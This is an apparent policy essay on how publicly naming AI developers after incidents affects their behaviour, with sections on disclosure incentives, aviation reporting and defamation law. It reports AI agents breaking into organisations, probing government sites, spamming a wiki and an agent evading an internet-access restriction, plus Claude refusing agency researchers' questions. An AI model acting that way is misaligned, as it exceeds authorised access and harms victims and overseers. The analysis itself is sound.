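| OpenAI pauses most work that lets its best models use tools, September | A new containment failure and Australia's complaint about Medicare | The new failure |
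| OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor results in internal safety tests | The internal tests |

Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused training meant to prepare the latest models for release, its first pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. METR and Redwood didn't publish their findings about the attack until 26 August, so they can't have caused the first pause. OpenAI also had another reason for caution, since it had said on 7 August that it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the highest level of cyber danger in its framework.

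The attack was publicized almost immediately, so it is hard to know what OpenAI would have done if nobody outside the company had found out. As a rough comparison, OpenAI announced no pause in June, when its agents entered the Medicare portal and filled DseWiki with messages. Publicity might explain the difference. OpenAI also might not have known about some of the earlier incidents yet, or might have thought them less serious than an attack by hundreds of agents. The DseWiki activity stopped soon after OpenAI's employees apparently found it, so the company may have acted quietly in at least one case.

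The September events show why timing alone is poor evidence that naming changed a developer's behaviour. Australia's prime minister publicly criticised OpenAI on 24 September, and news of a second, broader pause followed within days. Press reports linked the pause to incidents involving AI agents, though they disagreed about which. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI's own report traced the pause to 20 September, when an agent in training got round a restriction on its internet access. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

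A similar coincidence happened on 28 September, when the AI Security Institute published its unflattering results for GPT-6 Astra. On the same day, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in OpenAI's own tests.

There is better evidence that one company's trouble affects its rivals. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency reported that these tests dated back to April. Anthropic probably looked harder at its old tests because of what had happened at OpenAI. It said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

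This resembles Johnson's finding that a press release affects similar workplaces nearby. But OpenAI had named itself, and Anthropic learned that tests like its own could go badly wrong. That would have given Anthropic good reason to check even if it cared nothing for its reputation.

Pending law is a weaker explanation for these pauses. New York's RAISE Act had not taken effect, and none of the laws discussed earlier requires a developer to stop training after an incident. Developers may still have hoped that visible caution would make legislators less strict.

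### Did naming cost developers money or staff?

The public figures show no sign that the attack on Hugging Face hurt OpenAI's business. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 29 September that OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, compared with $852 billion in March. The same day, Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. The Business Times had reported more than $40 billion in mid-August. Such a large increase in six weeks is implausible, so the two revenue figures may not measure the same thing, but neither suggests that customers were leaving in large numbers.

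These numbers don't rule out a financial cost from naming, because OpenAI might have grown faster or asked for a higher valuation without the attack. Economists often measure the cost of bad news by the change in a company's share price that day, but OpenAI had no public share price then. The valuation in a funding round reflects months of good and bad news. The Business Times headline about revenue also mentioned a forthcoming public share offering. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must disclose major lawsuits to investors, so an offering would give a clearer picture of how much investors care about them.

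The main accounts of the attack don't name any customer that dropped OpenAI because of it. A bank that chose a different supplier would probably not announce it, and a company that has built its software around one developer's models may find it expensive to switch. Customers may also have seen little point in switching when Anthropic, Google and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. When every large developer is named, buyers learn that the whole industry has a problem, but this doesn't help them choose a supplier.

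The evidence about staff is just as limited. NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September and warned that AI could kill everyone. His reported warning was about the technology in general, so we can learn little from it about whether employees leave when someone accuses their company of unsafe practices.

Regulators have reacted much more visibly. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI 13 days after its admission, and California has since sued the company. Publicity gave them evidence and a reason to act, but it is too early to know whether legal pressure will change how OpenAI tests its models.

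### What a simulation assumes about official warnings

Because there is so little real evidence, researchers have started to simulate how the industry responds to evaluations. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with six fictional developers, 51 groups of customers, funders, a news outlet and a regulator. It runs for 40 rounds, each representing a month. Language models control the developers, funders and regulator in some runs, and fixed rules control them in others.

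When the simulated regulator publishes an advisory, business customers and cautious individuals reduce their trust in public leaderboards by 10%, a figure that Dave and colleagues assumed rather than measured. The advisory doesn't lower customers' opinion of any particular developer, so it is closer to a general warning about test scores than to naming.

Even under this assumption, the direct effect is small. Customers in the simulation judge a developer by combining its leaderboard score with their own experience. Suppose a model scores 0.8 on the leaderboard, but a cautious customer rates it 0.6 from experience. This customer initially weights the two equally and expects a quality of 0.70. After the advisory, the leaderboard's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.45 and the expected quality falls to 0.69, a drop that would lead few customers to change supplier.

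Incidents matter far more in the simulation. In one run, a critical incident reduced the leading developer's market share by 36 percentage points in a single month. That result also depends on the rules Dave and colleagues wrote, and nothing comparable seems to have happened to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack.

The paper's main experiment studied gaming, not advisories, by comparing tests that developers can see with tests that evaluators keep private. In the runs with language models, keeping tests private brought scores closer to what customers experienced on 10 of 13 tests but widened the gap on the other three. Secret tests therefore don't fully solve the problem with the surgeons' scores.

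Dave and colleagues say their simulation produces hypotheses and doesn't predict any real market. Researchers could check the assumption about advisories fairly easily by asking corporate buyers to choose between AI models, showing half of them an official warning about one developer, and seeing how many change their minds.

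## Does naming punish the developers that disclose most?

Publicity could also make developers more secretive. A company that looks for incidents, publishes what it finds and lets evaluators in produces much of the evidence that officials then use against it, while one that keeps poor records and stays silent gives them very little. If only the open company ends up in court, its rivals' lawyers will advise them to disclose less, and the public will hear about fewer incidents.

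California's lawsuit against OpenAI supports this worry. NPR noted that the state drew partly on the company's own disclosures, and the figure of more than 80 losses of control also came from OpenAI. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cited an OpenAI research report that found AI models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Other developers could use that finding to make their models safer, so everyone would have lost if OpenAI had withheld it for fear of a lawsuit.

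Warning victims is also risky. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* that the company faced growing legal risk after it alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity. Each organisation now knows whom to sue, and some might never have noticed the activity without the warning.

OpenAI replied that California singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. That reply weakens the argument that the state punishes openness, because Anthropic also disclosed break-ins, and a state that wanted to punish disclosure could have sued Anthropic too. The scale of the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's earlier promises about monitoring better explain why California sued OpenAI.

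### How much did OpenAI volunteer?

Outsiders were the first to report several of the incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face and the messages on DseWiki. According to *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, OpenAI officials knew about the wiki activity and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the public software package store RubyGems, only after third parties had reported them.

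OpenAI later said that the wiki activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The first point can be defended, since anyone can edit DseWiki. But the agents had taken over somebody else's website, and its owner had good reason to want to know.

Officials have complained too. Australia criticized OpenAI over the Medicare breach, and Bonta's office told the Los Angeles Times that the company hadn't answered its "detailed questions" about other incidents. OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its rivals have also been slow to disclose incidents. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reported that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI all revealed incidents months after they happened.

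On 16 September OpenAI introduced a voluntary system for disclosing misbehaviour by its models, set out in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and published six reports. Any employee can flag a case. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, but it set no timetable for complex ones. The Hugging Face attack would have counted as complex, so the most serious incidents have no publication deadline.

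A company may need time to warn victims and fix weaknesses before it publishes details, but it could still set a deadline for a short notice that an incident had happened. OpenAI also decides which cases to publish, and it described the first six as an initial set rather than a full account. One of the six dated from October 2025.

The timing of the framework is evidence against the objection. OpenAI promised new reporting criteria in response to the criticism, and announced the framework 12 days after the DseWiki findings came out. Exposure seems to have made the company disclose more. In November, around the time California sued, OpenAI announced that it would let Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce examine its internal systems, according to Inc. Russia. Transluce had linked hacking attempts to OpenAI's agents only weeks earlier, so publishing criticism didn't stop it from being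 offered access.

Apollo's access is limited to models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material to protect security or intellectual property. OpenAI was also under exceptional scrutiny by then. A developer that nobody was watching might have reacted to the lawsuit by disclosing less.

### When does hiding an incident pay?

An example with invented numbers shows why scrutiny matters. Suppose Company X's AI agents broke into a hospital's computers during a test, and only the company knows. Disclosing the incident promptly would cost the company 10 units in legal fees and lost sales. Hiding it would cost nothing if nobody finds out and 40 units if somebody does.

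If the chance of discovery is *p*, hiding the incident costs 40 × *p* on average. That is less than 10 when *p* is below 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. A company that cares only about cost will therefore hide the incident if it thinks the chance of discovery is below 25%.

Outside investigators change the chance of discovery, but not the threshold above which disclosing is the better choice. If the chance is 20%, Company X loses 8 on average by hiding, so it stays quiet. If volunteers start searching the web for stray agents and raise the chance to 35%, it loses 14 on average by hiding and does better to disclose. Officials can also move the threshold by changing how much a company loses by disclosing or by being found out.

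| Policy | Cost of disclosing | Cost of being caught | Hiding pays if the chance of discovery is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 40 | 25% |
| Leniency for prompt reports | 6 | 40 | 15% |
| Heavier penalties for late reports | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Both | 6 | 100 | 6% |
| Harsher treatment of companies that disclose | 20 | 40 | 50% |

The last row shows the outcome OpenAI's defenders fear. If officials double the harm a company suffers from disclosing incidents and change nothing else, the company will hide them even when it thinks there is a 40% chance they will be discovered.

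Leniency can also backfire if it extends to companies that confess late. Suppose Company X confesses only after a journalist calls, and lenient officials reduce its loss from 40 to 15. The company then does better by hiding the incident unless the chance of discovery exceeds 10 ÷ 15, or 67%. Officials should therefore be lenient only with companies that report an incident before anyone else finds it.

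The example assumes that Company X knows about its own incident, but the company might prefer not to look. Suppose officials excuse honest ignorance, so that the company loses only 25 if an outsider finds an incident it never noticed. With a 30% chance of discovery, its average loss is 7.5 if it doesn't look, 10 if it discloses and 12 if it hides the incident. The company does best by switching off its monitoring. Leniency for disclosure therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor, or it will mainly help companies that were already looking.

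Real companies also care about things these numbers don't include, such as whether the hospital's patients are safe. They may expect openness to win customers, or worry that an investigation of one hidden incident will uncover the rest. And a manager may hide an incident to keep his job, even if disclosing it would be better for the company.

### How aviation encourages people to report mistakes

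In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way into Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach about six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began inviting confidential reports in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA can't punish pilots, and its staff remove identifying details before adding a report to a public database.

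Reporters also receive limited immunity. Under Advisory Circular 00-46, the FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the breach was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within 10 days and it has found no other violation by the pilot in the previous five years. Crimes, accidents and incompetence don't qualify.

The American system receives many reports, but it is hard to know how many of them pilots would have sent without immunity. Denmark offers a clearer before-and-after comparison. In 2001 its parliament protected air traffic controllers from punishment if they reported an incident within 72 hours, with exceptions such as accidents and sabotage. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), from an international aviation safety group, found that reports rose from 15 in the previous year to 980 in the first year of the new system.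 Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose much less, to between 40 and 50, so most of the increase came from less serious events.

An increase that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But Denmark also made reporting compulsory and made it an offence to breach a reporter's confidentiality, so the figures don't show how much of the increase came from immunity alone.

A controller who reports a mistake is also in a different position from a company protecting its revenue. The FAA has a separate programme for companies, which lets them avoid fines if they disclose their violations before the FAA learns of them and then fix the cause. In 2007 Southwest Airlines used it to report that it had missed compulsory checks for cracks on 46 aircraft. It then kept flying the planes for days, and an FAA supervisor let it. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and Southwest eventually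 agreed to pay $7.5 million. A confidential programme like this needs someone independent of both the company and the regulator who can check that the company has fixed the problem.

### Confidential reporting by AI developers

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues proposed that developers report risks and incidents, including near misses, to governments, independent experts and one another. Only governments would see commercially sensitive details of how companies build and deploy their models. A developer would receive its rivals' reports only if it contributed its own.

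This rule gives companies a reason to take part. If rivals' warnings are worth 4 units to Company X, its net loss from disclosing falls from 10 to 6, which moves the threshold as far as leniency did. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, which would be among the companies reporting, so the proposal probably reflects some knowledge of what a developer would accept as well as some of Google DeepMind's interests.

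The proposal doesn't separate learning from punishment as clearly as aviation does. Kolt and colleagues list the Federal Trade Commission, which is now investigating several developers, among the possible recipients. A company might hesitate to confess to it, as pilots hesitated to confess to the FAA. But Kolt and colleagues want the recipients to have the legal authority to respond, because an agency without it might collect warnings that nobody acts on. One solution would be for a neutral body to collect reports of minor incidents and pass on the technical lessons, while developers reported severe incidents directly to a regulator.

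In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recommend a similar division by severity, with compulsory reporting for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reporting for lesser ones. They warn that a broad or vague duty to report could discourage reporters or overwhelm officials with poor reports. Their system covers AI already in use, so legislators would have to extend it to include an internal test like the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

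Daniel Ho, who told Myrow that a lawsuit could produce a fuller account of that attack, co-wrote the paper. The two positions are compatible because a confidential system can collect many small warnings that would never justify a lawsuit, and a court can demand records that a company wouldn't volunteer.

Nobody has yet shown that confidential reporting would work for AI developers. California's SB 53 may provide some early evidence, but its first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027. If reported incidents rise after that, it will be hard to tell whether more incidents are happening or developers are reporting a larger share of them.

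### What does the public lose when names are removed?

An anonymous summary might report ten break-ins without showing whether ten developers had one each or one developer had all ten. The first pattern suggests a problem with the industry's methods, while the second suggests a careless company. Journalists also couldn't check whether an unnamed company had kept its promise to fix the problem.

Anonymity also removes the pressure that made American workplaces safer after OSHA's press releases. That loss may be acceptable for near misses, because anonymous reports can reveal dangers before anyone gets hurt. Anonymity is much harder to justify when an intrusion has already harmed an outsider, who should at least learn whose system was responsible.

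The National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation accidents and publishes reports that name the airline and the aircraft's maker. Federal law keeps the Board's conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages, although the parties can still use the underlying facts. The public learns what went wrong, and the companies have less reason to treat the investigation as a trial. An AI accident board could follow the same rule, but it would need legal powers to obtain a developer's records.

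### Staff who speak up

Outsiders can find agents' messages on a public wiki, but they are unlikely to notice an incident that stays inside a developer's own network. If their chance of discovering it is 2%, Company X does better by hiding it under every policy in the table. Whistleblowers matter most in these cases because they may already know what happened, so investigators don't have to rely on the company to disclose it.

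Suppose ten employees know about the incident and each has a 3% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%, which is just enough to make disclosure cheaper than concealment at the original costs. But fear of losing their jobs could silence all ten at once. The company could also tell fewer people about each incident, which would make a leak less likely but would stop its engineers from learning from the mistake.

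Employees have exposed wrongdoing in other industries. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that employees brought to light 17% of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies, compared with 7% for the federal securities regulator. The study covers only frauds that somebody discovered, and accountants may recognise financial fraud more easily than engineers recognise unsafe testing.

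Sources inside AI companies have reasons to be cautious beyond California's allegation that OpenAI discouraged staff from speaking up. In 2025 OpenAI demanded that the Midas Project and Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, hand over communications with former OpenAI employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Calvin called this intimidation. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied that and said the demands were part of the company's legal dispute with Elon Musk and aimed to uncover conflicts of interest. Whatever the motive, a former employee who had written to either group in confidence could reasonably have worried that OpenAI would read the messages.

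Not everything insiders disclose is evidence about a company's practices. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control in the near future. This prediction about the technology deserves attention, but it doesn't establish what OpenAI did wrong before the Hugging Face attack.

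## What legal protection do named developers and their critics have?

A developer that thinks a critic has named it unfairly can reply in public or sue. In the United States, it would probably lose a suit against an evaluator that made an honest mistake. It has a better chance in England, where the critic usually has to prove that the accusation is true.

### Suing an evaluator in the United States

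Defamation means publishing a false statement of fact that damages somebody's reputation. In the US, a developer that is a public figure must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the evaluator knew the statement was false, or seriously doubted it and published anyway. The Supreme Court created this rule for public officials in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later extended it to public figures. OpenAI and Anthropic are so prominent in debates about AI safety that they would struggle to deny being public figures in a dispute about it. A little-known start-up might only have to prove that the evaluator was careless.

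Product disparagement is a separate legal claim that covers false statements about what a company sells, such as a false report that a model deletes files. The developer generally has to prove that the statement cost it money, for example by identifying a customer who left, which can be difficult even when the report was wrong.

The leading case on critical reviews is *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984). Consumer Reports had written that the sound of instruments played through a Bose loudspeaker tended to wander "about the room". The engineer who tested it had heard the sound move along the wall between the two speakers. The trial judge decided that the engineer must have known the difference and ruled for Bose. The Supreme Court disagreed, because choosing the wrong words to describe an odd effect isn't lying. It also told appeal judges to examine the evidence of actual malice for themselves,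 which gives reviewers who lose at trial a second chance. The Court assumed for this case that the actual malice rule applied to product disparagement, but did not decide whether it always should.

Suppose an evaluator reports that Company X's model deleted files in 14 of 100 runs, but a bug in the evaluator's software caused six of the deletions. The figure is false and harmful, but an evaluator that had no idea about the bug did not act with actual malice. If Company X then sends logs that prove the bug, and the evaluator still repeats the figure in its next report, the company has a much stronger case.

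### Why it is safer to show the facts

Writing "in our opinion" does not protect a critic from a lawsuit if the statement contains or implies a fact that could be proved false in court. The Supreme Court held this in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), because a reader who sees "in my opinion he is a liar" will assume that the writer knows of a lie. If a critic sets out the true facts behind a judgement, readers can see that it is only a judgement and make up their own minds.

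| Invented statement | Likely treatment in an American court |
|---|---|
| "Company X's monitoring is unsafe." | Uncertain, because it may imply facts that the critic hasn't revealed |
| "Company X reported that an alert went unread for two days. We think that is unsafe." | Protected opinion, if the company did report that |
| The same statement, when the company reported two hours | A false statement of fact, despite "we think" |
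| "Company X switched off its alerts to save money." | A statement of fact, which the company can try to prove false |

This protection helps critics who make practice findings, which often combine facts with a judgement about what a careful developer would do. The Midas Project's accusation that OpenAI violated SB 53 had some of this protection because it relied on public passages in OpenAI's framework and system card. An evaluator that relies on an anonymous employee can't show readers as much of its evidence.

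Scientific findings have similar protection. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a drug maker sued over a journal article that compared treatments for premature babies. A federal appeals court ruled that contested scientific conclusions are not grounds for a false advertising claim if the authors describe their data and methods accurately and haven't faked the data. An AI evaluator that publishes its prompts, the model's version and the safeguards in place would therefore be safer from a lawsuit, and its findings would be easier to check.

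### Suing an evaluator in England

Under the Defamation Act 2013 in English law, a business that sues a critic has to show that the statement caused it serious financial loss or is likely to. If it can show this, the critic needs a defence.

Truth is a defence to defamation, but the critic has to prove it, and the evidence may be in the developer's own records. An evaluator that accuses Company X of ignoring alerts might be right and still lose because it can't get the alert history.

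A critic can also rely on honest opinion. The statement must indicate what the opinion is based on, the critic must have held that opinion, and an honest person must have been able to hold it on the facts that existed at the time. An evaluator that got a fact wrong can instead argue that it reasonably believed publication was in the public interest. A judge will consider what the evaluator did to check the accusation, including whether it asked the developer about it. Peer-reviewed articles in scientific journals have separate protection unless the authors acted with malice.

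Whether a court treats a statement as fact or opinion can decide a libel case. The British Chiropractic Association sued the science writer Simon Singh for writing that it "happily promotes bogus treatments". In 2009 a judge treated the phrase as a factual claim that the association was knowingly dishonest, which Singh would have found very hard to prove. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2010 that it was opinion, and the association dropped the case. By then Singh had been through two years of expensive litigation.

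Malicious falsehood, England's equivalent of product disparagement, is less threatening because the company must prove that the statement was false and malicious. The SPEECH Act, a 2010 US federal law, also gives American evaluators some protection from English judgments. It stops American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that don't meet American free speech standards or their equivalent.

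### Suing a government

A developer has even less chance of winning a defamation case against an American official. Federal law bars such claims against the US government. In *Kilgore v. Younger* (1982), California's Supreme Court ruled that a man could not sue the state's attorney general for releasing a report at a press conference that linked the man to organised crime. Attorney General Bonta would probably have the same protection for his press statements about OpenAI. A separate privilege covers allegations in the state's complaint.

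A developer could argue instead that the government violated its constitutional right to due process, meaning a fair procedure before the state takes away liberty or property. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police in Louisville sent shopkeepers a flyer of "active shoplifters" that included Edward Davis, who had not been convicted. The Supreme Court held that damage to his reputation alone did not violate this right. Lawyers call the resulting test "stigma-plus", because a person must show both a stigma and the loss of some legal right or status.

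A critical report from a government testing institute would usually fail this test. For example, CAISI, now CAISSI, announced that it had found "shortcomings and risks" in DeepSeek's models but didn't ban anyone from using them. For the same reason, federal courts have refused to review some official advice. In *Industrial Safety Equipment Association v. EPA* (1988), manufacturers challenged a government guide that recommended against most certified types of respirator for work with asbestos. Although the guide was bad for sales, they lost because it had no legal force.

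The FTC can also publicise accusations that it hasn't proved. In *FTC v. Cinderella Career & Finishing Schools* (1968), a federal appeals court allowed the agency to issue a factual press release about a pending deception case. But in 1970 the same court threw out the FTC's decision against the school, partly because the agency's chairman had appeared to condemn the school in a speech before he voted on the case. The FTC was acting as both prosecutor and judge, so its chairman had to keep an open mind.

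The second *Cinderella* ruling would matter if the FTC brought its own case against an AI developer and decided it internally. It is of little help to OpenAI against California because a judge will decide whether Bonta's accusations are true.

### Anthropic and the "supply chain risk" label

In 2026 Anthropic went to court after the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" to national security. The label arose from a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models, not from a finding that the company trained, tested or secured them unsafely. The case is still relevant because it tests when an official label gives a company legal rights.

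The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. The same day, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* reports that no other American company had received the label by September.

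Hegseth relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. Anthropic won in California in August and lost in September before the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | Section 3252, which requires a threat from an "adversary" | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers "any person" |
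| Did the government need to show bad intent? | Yes | No |
| Did it owe Anthropic a hearing first? | Yes | No, because it needed to act quickly |
| Did it punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted over a contract |
| Result | Label struck down | Label upheld, 2–1 |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied the stigma-plus test in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The stigma was an official label that treated Anthropic as an adversary of the United States, and the "plus" was the loss of its right to compete for federal work. Lin cited a 1971 case about public notices that named people as excessive drinkers and barred shops from selling them alcohol. She also cited a D.C. Circuit ruling, issued nine days before her order, in favour of Hesai, which the government had listed as a "Chinese military company".

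Anthropic was therefore entitled to see the unclassified evidence and reply before the label took effect, unless the matter was truly urgent. The government justified the label only with a four-page memo, in which it warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it can't access or change a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government stopped defending the claim. Judge Lin concluded that Anthropic could easily have corrected this misunderstanding if given the chance.

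The D.C. Circuit took a much broader view of what makes a supplier risky. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks can count as "manipulating" it, whatever the developer's motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers only deliberate subversion or deception. She warned that the government could now label any contractor a risk for enforcing restrictions that officials dislike.

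Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority relied partly on an episode in which Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency. Judge Lin had examined an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic had worked to fix the problem, and she found no sign that the agency thought the refusals were malicious or even careless.

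The courts also disagreed about how much the label had harmed Anthropic's reputation. The D.C. Circuit was sceptical of the harm because investors had reportedly come to value the company at more than $900 billion. It added that cancelling an ordinary contract for the same stated reasons would have been just as damaging. In California, Judge Lin gave little weight to the government's argument that Anthropic's revenue was growing, because the growth came after she had temporarily blocked the label.

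One court required bad intent and the other didn't because they applied different statutes. The difference in statutes doesn't fully explain why the courts disagreed about free speech and advance notice, since both were applying the Constitution to largely the same events.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had let the Pentagon label it a security risk without a prior hearing and despite evidence of retaliation, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later the judges had not decided, although Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought they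 would probably agree to rehear it. The government's appeal against Judge Lin's earlier temporary order was still pending in October.

The label that the D.C. Circuit upheld remains in force for now, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advised defence contractors to keep treating it as binding. If the government barred a developer from federal contracts after finding its practices unsafe, the developer could cite Judge Lin's ruling to demand a hearing first. The government would cite the D.C. Circuit's ruling to argue that it had to act before a hearing. Neither ruling would give a developer the right to a hearing over a report that criticised it without barring it from anything.

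### Contracts that restrict evaluators

Truth is a defence to defamation, but an evaluator can still lose a case for publishing true information that it had agreed by contract to keep secret. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991) that the First Amendment's protection of free speech didn't excuse newspapers that named a source after promising not to.

Evaluators with access to unreleased models usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement. Some developers also ask to review the report before publication. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff required the right to approve the text, and said its other published reports had no such condition. A developer may have a good reason to remove trade secrets or details that would help criminals. But a right to approve the whole text also lets the developer block criticism, and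 readers can't tell what a draft contained.

An evaluator that tests a public product avoids these agreements but still has to accept the terms of service. AI companies commonly forbid users from bypassing safeguards, which a safety tester may need to do. The usual penalty is a suspended account. The artist Reid Southen reported that Midjourney repeatedly banned him in 2023 while he was testing whether its image generator would reproduce copyrighted film scenes.

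In the United States, the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids clauses in standard contracts that stop individuals from publishing reviews, and it counts a "performance assessment" as a review. But it doesn't give anyone a right to keep an account with a company or to break the company's other rules while testing.

Breaching a company's terms of service is unlikely to be a crime on its own. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge found that researchers who planned to create fake accounts to test websites for discrimination would not violate the main federal hacking law. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, and it is less clear how the policy applies to research on bias or dangerous advice. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to create an exemption for AI safety research, partly because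 it thought the main obstacles were account bans and terms of service, which copyright law couldn't remove.

### Lawsuits and subpoenas against critics

A company can use a contract claim to avoid the difficult rules of defamation law. In 2023 X Corp., which owns the social network X, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had published reports on hate speech on the network. The company accused the group of collecting posts in breach of X's terms and of improperly accessing data held by another company, but it didn't claim defamation. It sought compensation for advertising revenue that it said it had lost because of the reports.

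A federal judge in California, Charles Breyer, dismissed X's lawsuit in March 2024 and wrote that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X appealed. Breyer relied partly on California's law against strategic lawsuits against public participation (SLAPPs), which are suits meant to silence critics by making them pay for lawyers. The law lets a critic ask the judge to dismiss a claim that arises from speech on a public issue. The company must then show, early in the case, that it has a reasonable chance of winning. If it can't, it usually has to pay the critic's legal costs.

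The outcome can depend on where the company sues. X also sued Media Matters, a watchdog that had reported big companies' advertisements appearing beside pro-Nazi posts on X. It filed the case in federal court in Texas, where defendants can't use the state's anti-SLAPP law. X didn't deny that the advertisements had appeared beside those posts, but said Media Matters had engineered the result by following only extremist accounts and major brands. The judge allowed the case to proceed in August 2024. Media Matters had already laid off staff that May.

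An AI developer could make the same argument against an evaluator that switched off a model's safeguards or repeated a test until something went wrong. The evaluator's best answer would be to describe the test conditions clearly beside the headline result.

The US has no federal anti-SLAPP law, and many states have weaker protection than California or none. England's 2023 law covers only suits over speech about economic crime, such as fraud, so it would rarely help someone who criticises how a developer tests its models. The EU's anti-SLAPP directive is broader but mainly covers cross-border cases.

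Subpoenas can also burden critics who aren't being sued. OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits in 2025, including The Midas Project and Encode, during its dispute with Elon Musk, according to NBC News. Some had criticised OpenAI's plan to change its corporate structure. OpenAI also asked Encode's Nathan Calvin about his communications on SB 53, a bill he had supported. The company said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics.

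That question was legitimate for a company in litigation with Musk, but it is harder to see why OpenAI needed so many private messages about legislation to answer it. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment at the time, said publicly that the subpoenas didn't "seem great". Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said that insurers later refused to cover the group against claims over its publications. A critic can ask a judge to narrow or cancel a subpoena but has to pay a lawyer to do so.

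### A safe harbour for researchers

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers protect people who study their models in good faith. Developers would promise not to sue researchers who follow rules such as reporting dangerous flaws responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. For the account protection, an independent body would decide who qualifies or hear appeals. More than 350 people signed a letter supporting the idea.

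Researchers need protection from both lawsuits and account closures. A developer that promises not to sue can still end a study by closing the researcher's account, and a researcher who keeps the account may still fear a lawsuit when the results are published. Longpre and colleagues noted that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta already had programmes that rewarded people for reporting security flaws, and some included legal protection. But Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which weakens the protection for anyone whose findings would embarrass them.

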